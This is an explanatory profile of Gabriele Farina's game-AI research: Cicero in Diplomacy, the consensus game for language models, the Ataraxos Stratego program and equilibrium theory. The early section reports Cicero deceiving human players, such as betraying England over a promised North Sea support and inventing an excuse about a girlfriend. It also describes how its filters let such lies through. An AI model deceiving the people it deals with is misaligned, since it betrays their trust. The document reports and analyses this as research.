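The anchored rule had much the same effect as classifying messages as true or false, which Cicero did not do explicitly during play. Suppose an ally promises the first action in the earlier example, so the imitation network gives it a probability of 0.9, but the second action would betray Cicero and earn the ally one more point. At λ = 0.1, the planner would give betrayal a probability close to 1. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used Cicero's reward model to detect proposals that were likely to be deceptive.

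Critics have concentrated on the lies Cicero told, while Farina's remarks are about lies told to it. The *Science* paper described the program as "largely honest and helpful", and team member Mike Lewis wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game transcripts and found several cases of deception that the *Science* paper had not reported. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to support England there and told Germany that England believed the promise. In another exchange, it explained a ten-minute outage by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

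The team had defended Cicero before this critique appeared, while answering questions on Reddit in December 2022. MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero might change its planned move but "does not intentionally lie". Cicero wrote each message to fit its current plan and then planned again, so a promise could match the plan when sent but no longer match it a minute later. Park and colleagues reply that this can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed on the attack before it made the promise. *we need to talk about cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the plan could technically have changed between every pair of messages. Its author finds this an absurd view of deception and would judge Cicero by how its messages and moves affected other players.

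Cicero's design allowed it to make false statements even without a plan to deceive. In a test, one filter caught only 65% of the messages that contradicted its plan. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned move less valuable, which would tend to keep an attack secret from its target. Intents covered only moves, so they could not keep the excuse about the girlfriend truthful. Park and colleagues give examples rather than a rate of deception, so their evidence is stronger against "never" than against "largely". Meta did not contest the deceptions when the critique appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. It told the news agency AFP that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, according to Inquirer's *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*.

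However, Cicero was not an especially skilled liar. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tested it in two dozen games with people, totaling more than 200 player-hours. Cicero won most of them through strategy rather than persuasion or deception. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero didn't react much to what others told it. People also lied to it more once they recognized it as an AI.

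### The consensus game

At MIT, Farina applied the same penalty to language models. A model can answer a question by producing an answer or by judging whether a proposed answer is correct, and the results often disagree. *The Consensus Game* (2023), presented at ICLR 2024, treats this as a game between two players who both use the same model. Farina wrote the paper with Yikang Shen and with Athul Paul Jacob and Jacob Andreas, who had also worked on piKL.

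A coin flip decides whether the first player, the generator, is told to give a correct or an incorrect answer. The generator picks one from a list of candidates. The second player, the discriminator, sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both score 1 if the guess is right.

The players could agree on a wrong answer. Asked where Barack Obama was born, they would get a perfect score by treating "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect. Each player is therefore penalized for moving away from an anchor strategy based on the model's original probabilities. The players run piKL for 5,000 rounds, which takes about 0.2 seconds, and the method then ranks the candidates by the final strategies. The language model needs no further training.

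The generator's anchor also corrects for answers that are likely under either instruction. If an answer has a probability of 0.4 under both, its score for being correct is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4), or 0.5. An answer with a probability of 0.2 under the instruction to answer correctly and 0.05 under the instruction to answer incorrectly scores 0.8. The generator's starting strategy is proportional to these scores.

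The team tested the method on Meta's LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests. The "after the game" column uses the discriminator's final strategy.

| Test and model | Model's most probable answer | Generator's anchor alone | Discriminator's anchor alone | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science), 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
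| RACE-High (reading), 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| MMLU (many subjects), 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers), 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, the small model beat Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and scored 53.0%. But the generator's anchor alone beat PaLM and accounted for most of the improvement, while the game added less than two points. On HHH, the game did considerably worse than the discriminator's anchor, though other penalty settings raised the score to 70.6%. On grade-school math problems, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 23.0% with the method and 22.5% with a simple majority vote over 20 attempts, a difference within the margin of error.

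PaLM dates from 2022 and these LLaMA models from early 2023. Current models are far better at such questions, so the comparison with PaLM is now mainly of historical interest.

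## What has he worked on at MIT, and what has he said about AI?

At MIT, Farina helped build Ataraxos, a program that beat the most decorated human player of the board game Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Samuel Sokota of Carnegie Mellon was the lead author and Farina the senior author. *Nature* published the work on September 30, 2026 (Zewe, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, 2026).

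In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a 10-by-10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces and usually removes the lower-ranked one. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The search methods behind the best poker programs need more computation as the number of possibilities grows, so they are impractical for Stratego.

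*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepMind's DeepNash, which avoided the problem by not searching. DeepNash reached the level of human experts, but the best players could still beat it.

### How Ataraxos works

Ataraxos learns by self-play, without human games. A setup network arranges the pieces, a move network plays the game, and both learn from the result.

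Self-play tends to go in circles when information is hidden. A program that learns rock-paper-scissors against itself and drifts toward rock will next learn to play paper, then scissors, and may never settle on the even mix. Ataraxos limits this with a method based on magnetic mirror descent, a learning rule that Sokota and other colleagues published in 2023. In each update, the new strategy π maximizes

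expected payoff − α · KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_old).

The penalty weighted by α works as in piKL, but the anchor ρ is close to random play instead of human play. This anchor picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves. The other penalty keeps the new strategy close to the previous one, π_old, and η sets how large a step the program may take.

The pull toward random play steadies the learning but makes the final strategy worse, so Ataraxos starts with a strong pull and lowers α during training. Large steps would set off the circling again once the pull is weak, so the steps also start large and shrink. When the team weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost its variety. It then had trouble learning more and was often easy to exploit.

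A third network, the belief network, learns from the finished program's games to estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are. In a match, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, with likelier ones coming up more often.
2. For each candidate move, Ataraxos plays on from these positions, using the move network for both sides, and estimates who is ahead at the end.
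3. It applies the formula above once more, with the move network's probabilities as π_old and the new estimates as payoffs. It then draws its move at random from the resulting strategy.

Search is thus one extra training step that affects only the current move. Sokota, Farina and others had developed this idea in a paper presented at ICLR 2024.

Suppose the move network gives two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the anchor treats them equally. The search values them at 0.10 and 0.13, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In the match, the weight on staying close to the move network was 0.02 and the weight on the anchor was 0.002. With these weights, the second move's probability rises from 30% to about 64%. Without the penalty for leaving the move network's strategy, it would rise to almost 100%, even though the difference in value is tiny and might be an error. The team's tests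 show how much this matters:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| Search as used in the match | 2218 (2177–2266) |
| Search that assumes the opponent sets up and moves at random | 2148 (2108–2188) |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the move network's strategy | 1733 (1701–1761) |

Without the penalty, the program plays much worse with search than without it. The playouts assume the opponent plays like the move network, so the program adapts too much to that network's quirks, which other opponents don't share.

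### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch championships. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks in 2025, losing 15, drawing 4 and winning 1. With draws counted as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85%. An evenly matched program would have less than a 3 in 10,000 chance of doing this well, but that calculation treats the games as independent, which they were not, because Niemeijer could change his approach between games.

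Ataraxos played a fixed strategy and could not adapt. Niemeijer knew this, so he could probe for weaknesses and use them again. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had also worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program. The Ataraxos website has records of all 20 games.

Still, the series had only one human opponent, who had just 20 games to find a weakness. Stratego is also too large for anyone to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against Ataraxos. There is some evidence of how the program does against other players: attendees at the 2025 World Championship played 40 demonstration games against it and won two.

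Ataraxos has never played DeepNash. The team asked DeepMind for a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. The available comparisons are indirect:

| | Ataraxos | DeepNash |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 163 million | About 5.5 billion |
| Training hardware | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, plus 4 for four days | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months |
| Cost at 2025 prices | Under $8,000 | About $3 million to $4.5 million |
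| World Championship demonstration | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) |

The Ataraxos team estimated the cost of DeepNash, relying on one DeepNash author's memory of how long training took. The two demonstrations had different sets of opponents, but DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Niemeijer.

Part of the saving came from a fast simulator that Farina's team wrote for graphics chips. Ataraxos also learned more from each game. It trained only on moves that turned out much better or much worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and improved the final result.

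The team used the same design for three other games. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per side, the full program beat Niemeijer by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws. A version without search had already beaten him by a smaller margin and had also beaten two other top-ranked players. In the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, Ataraxos beat the best earlier programs. It also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With two players it averaged 24.65 points out of 25. Its partners were copies of itself, so the scores don't show how well it would cooperate with people, which was the main difficulty in Diplomacy.

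### General methods against specialized ones

Ataraxos learns with a policy-gradient method, a general kind of reinforcement learning that makes an action more likely if it worked out better than expected. Many researchers believed that such methods fail in games with hidden information because of the circling problem, so they instead adapted game-theoretic algorithms, such as CFR and fictitious play, to neural networks. In fictitious play, a player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies.

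Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues tested this belief in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025). Farina, Sokota, Kolter and Vinitsky were among the authors, and Sobhan Mohammadpour, a doctoral student at MIT, was one of three equal first authors.

Matches between programs are a poor test, because A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. The team instead measured exploitability, the average amount that a best-responding opponent would win if they played half the games on each side. This opponent can't see hidden cards but knows how the player would act with any hand. If J is player 1's expected payoff and the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, then

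exploitability = ½ · [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)],

where the maximum is over all strategies π₁′ for player 1 and the minimum is over all strategies π₂′ for player 2. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. Splitting evenly between rock and paper lowers it to 0.5, since the best reply, paper, wins half the time and draws half the time. The even mix of all three has an exploitability of 0, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

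An exact calculation has to cover the whole game, so earlier studies often used very small games such as Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that handles five much larger games in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. The five are two versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see their opponent's moves, two similar versions of the board game Hex, and Liar's Dice. These games have up to 30 billion states, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026).

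The team did 7,000 training runs with 350 combinations of settings. They tested four specialized methods, including the one behind DeepNash, and three general ones: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent. None of the specialized methods outperformed the general ones. Networks trained with policy gradients also won the head-to-head matches.

Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers tuned the general methods poorly. These methods need a stronger push toward random play in games than in single-agent problems, and people who expected them to fail had little reason to look for better settings. Sokota told MIT that the field hadn't done the engineering needed to tell which algorithms worked.

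Further support came from another group's work on a different game, Generals.io, in which players fight a war in real time and see only the area around their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program with PPO for seven days on four graphics chips. They even left out the penalty for moving away from the previous strategy, relying on PPO's own limit on the size of each update. The program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

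These findings count against part of the research tradition Farina comes from. CFR was central to his doctorate, and deep-learning methods derived from it did no better in this study than general policy-gradient methods. But the study did not test his predictive CFR, which stores a separate strategy for every decision point and remains practical when the game tree is small enough. It also covered only two-player zero-sum games, so it has little bearing on his work on correlated equilibrium. And the policy-gradient methods succeeded with the kind of penalty he had analyzed in the Diplomacy work, so game theory still helps explain why the training works, even if the training no longer needs a specialized algorithm.

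### Finding equilibria to many decimal places

Farina has also continued to work on theory with Ioannis Anagnostides and Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon, and with Brian Hu Zhang, who is now at MIT. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*, study a problem that covers both optimization and games. Given a set X of allowed points and a function F that assigns a direction to each point, the task is to find an x for which

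⟨F(x), x′ − x⟩ ≥ −ε for every x′ in X.

The angle brackets mean the inner product, which is negative when two arrows point in broadly opposite directions. If F is the slope of a cost function, the condition means that no small move within X lowers the cost noticeably. In a game, x lists all players' strategies and F gives the direction in which each player's payoff falls fastest. When each player's payoff is a concave function of their own strategy, the solutions are approximate Nash equilibria.

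The general problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, so researchers look for conditions that make it easier. The Minty condition, which dates from the 1960s, requires that some point x* satisfy

⟨F(x′), x′ − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x′ in X.

In other words, following −F from any point never leads directly away from x*. A cost function of one variable meets the condition if the cost never falls as one moves away from x*, even if the function isn't convex.

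Earlier algorithms that relied only on this condition took time that grew with a power of 1/ε. The new algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of dimensions and in log(1/ε). For an error of one trillionth, 1/ε is a trillion, but its base-2 logarithm is only about 40.

The algorithm builds on the ellipsoid method. It starts with a region that contains every possible x* and tests the point at the center. If the center *a* isn't a solution, the Minty condition implies that every x* lies on one side of a plane through *a*, so the algorithm can discard the other half and draw a smaller ellipsoid around what remains. But there may be only one x*, and it may lie exactly on the plane. The ellipsoid could then keep shrinking without the algorithm finding a solution.

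Anagnostides and colleagues fix this by taking a small step from *a* in the direction of −F, then using the value of F at the new point to make the cut. They prove that every x* is then at least a distance proportional to ε² from *a*'s side of the cut, so the ellipsoid can never become smaller than a certain volume. But each failed test shrinks it by at least a fixed proportion, so the tests can't keep failing, and the algorithm must reach a solution. The extra step resembles one that Galina Korpelevich added to gradient descent in 1976 to stop it from circling.

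The paper's second result covers two-player games that need not be zero-sum or meet the Minty condition. Finding a Nash equilibrium in such games is believed to be intractable, so the algorithm is guaranteed to find either an approximate Nash equilibrium or a *strict* coarse correlated equilibrium. In a strict one, a player who ignores the mediator and commits to a fixed strategy loses at least a certain amount, rather than just failing to gain.

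Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors lose a point when they draw. A mediator could choose at random among the six outcomes in which somebody wins, giving each player an average of 0. A player who opted out and decided beforehand to always play rock would win a third of the games and lose a point in the rest. That player would average −1/3, which is 1/3 of a point less than with the mediator.

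The proof uses the ellipsoids again. If they become too small, no x* can exist, and the points tested can be combined into a random mix that serves as the mediator's plan. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the guaranteed penalty for opting out is proportional to ε⁶, which is only one millionth when ε is 0.1. Both results are mainly of theoretical interest for now, since ellipsoid methods tend to be slow on large problems.

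### Strategies that people can check

Good strategies for games with hidden information are often random and hard to understand. If a security service has three patrols for ten buildings, for example, a random schedule keeps an attacker from predicting which buildings will be unguarded. But a manager who sees one day's schedule can't tell whether the program that produced it chose the right probabilities.

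Farina is working on this problem as a 2024 Early Career Fellow of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences program. He is looking for ways to balance how well a strategy performs against how easily people can interpret and verify it. According to the project description, opaque strategies are easier to misapply or exploit. Farina plans to test the methods on auction design and security games.

In 2025 he received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty. His homepage also lists the X-Window Consortium Career Development Chair at MIT. In 2026 he, Cullen Buie, Ericmoore Jossou and Farnaz Niroui received the Ruth and Joel Spira Awards for Excellence in Teaching, according to MIT EECS.

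### What he has said about AI

Farina told MIT News in 2026 that "machines are far better at bluffing than humans". His evidence comes from games such as poker and Stratego, where bluffing means choosing moves that hide information. Players who faced Ataraxos found its pieces unusually hard to read. They said it used some bluffs less often than people do, but also used bluffs that people consider too risky. Bluffing in these games is different from deceiving someone in conversation, at which Cicero was not especially skilled.

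In the same interview, Farina said he had been fascinated since his teens by the idea that people could build systems that outperform them. He hopes developers will use the techniques behind Ataraxos in other systems, and he is excited about strategic algorithms becoming part of what he calls "the broader AI revolution". He does not discuss AI risk or regulation in the interview.

He also sees uses outside recreation. He told MIT that "game" can mean any strategic interaction between several parties, and he told Zewe that real tasks often have too many possibilities to check one by one. Zewe's article names business negotiations, cybersecurity and military maneuvers as possible applications, though not in Farina's words. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund his work on Ataraxos.

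The main obstacle is that Ataraxos learned from 163 million simulated games with exact rules, and nobody has a comparable simulator for a negotiation or a war. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. *Ars Technica* raised the same objection in an article quoted in MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*. The team replied that work on any real problem starts with a simplified model. That is true, but a strategy nearly unbeatable in the model may still fail if the model leaves out something an opponent can use.
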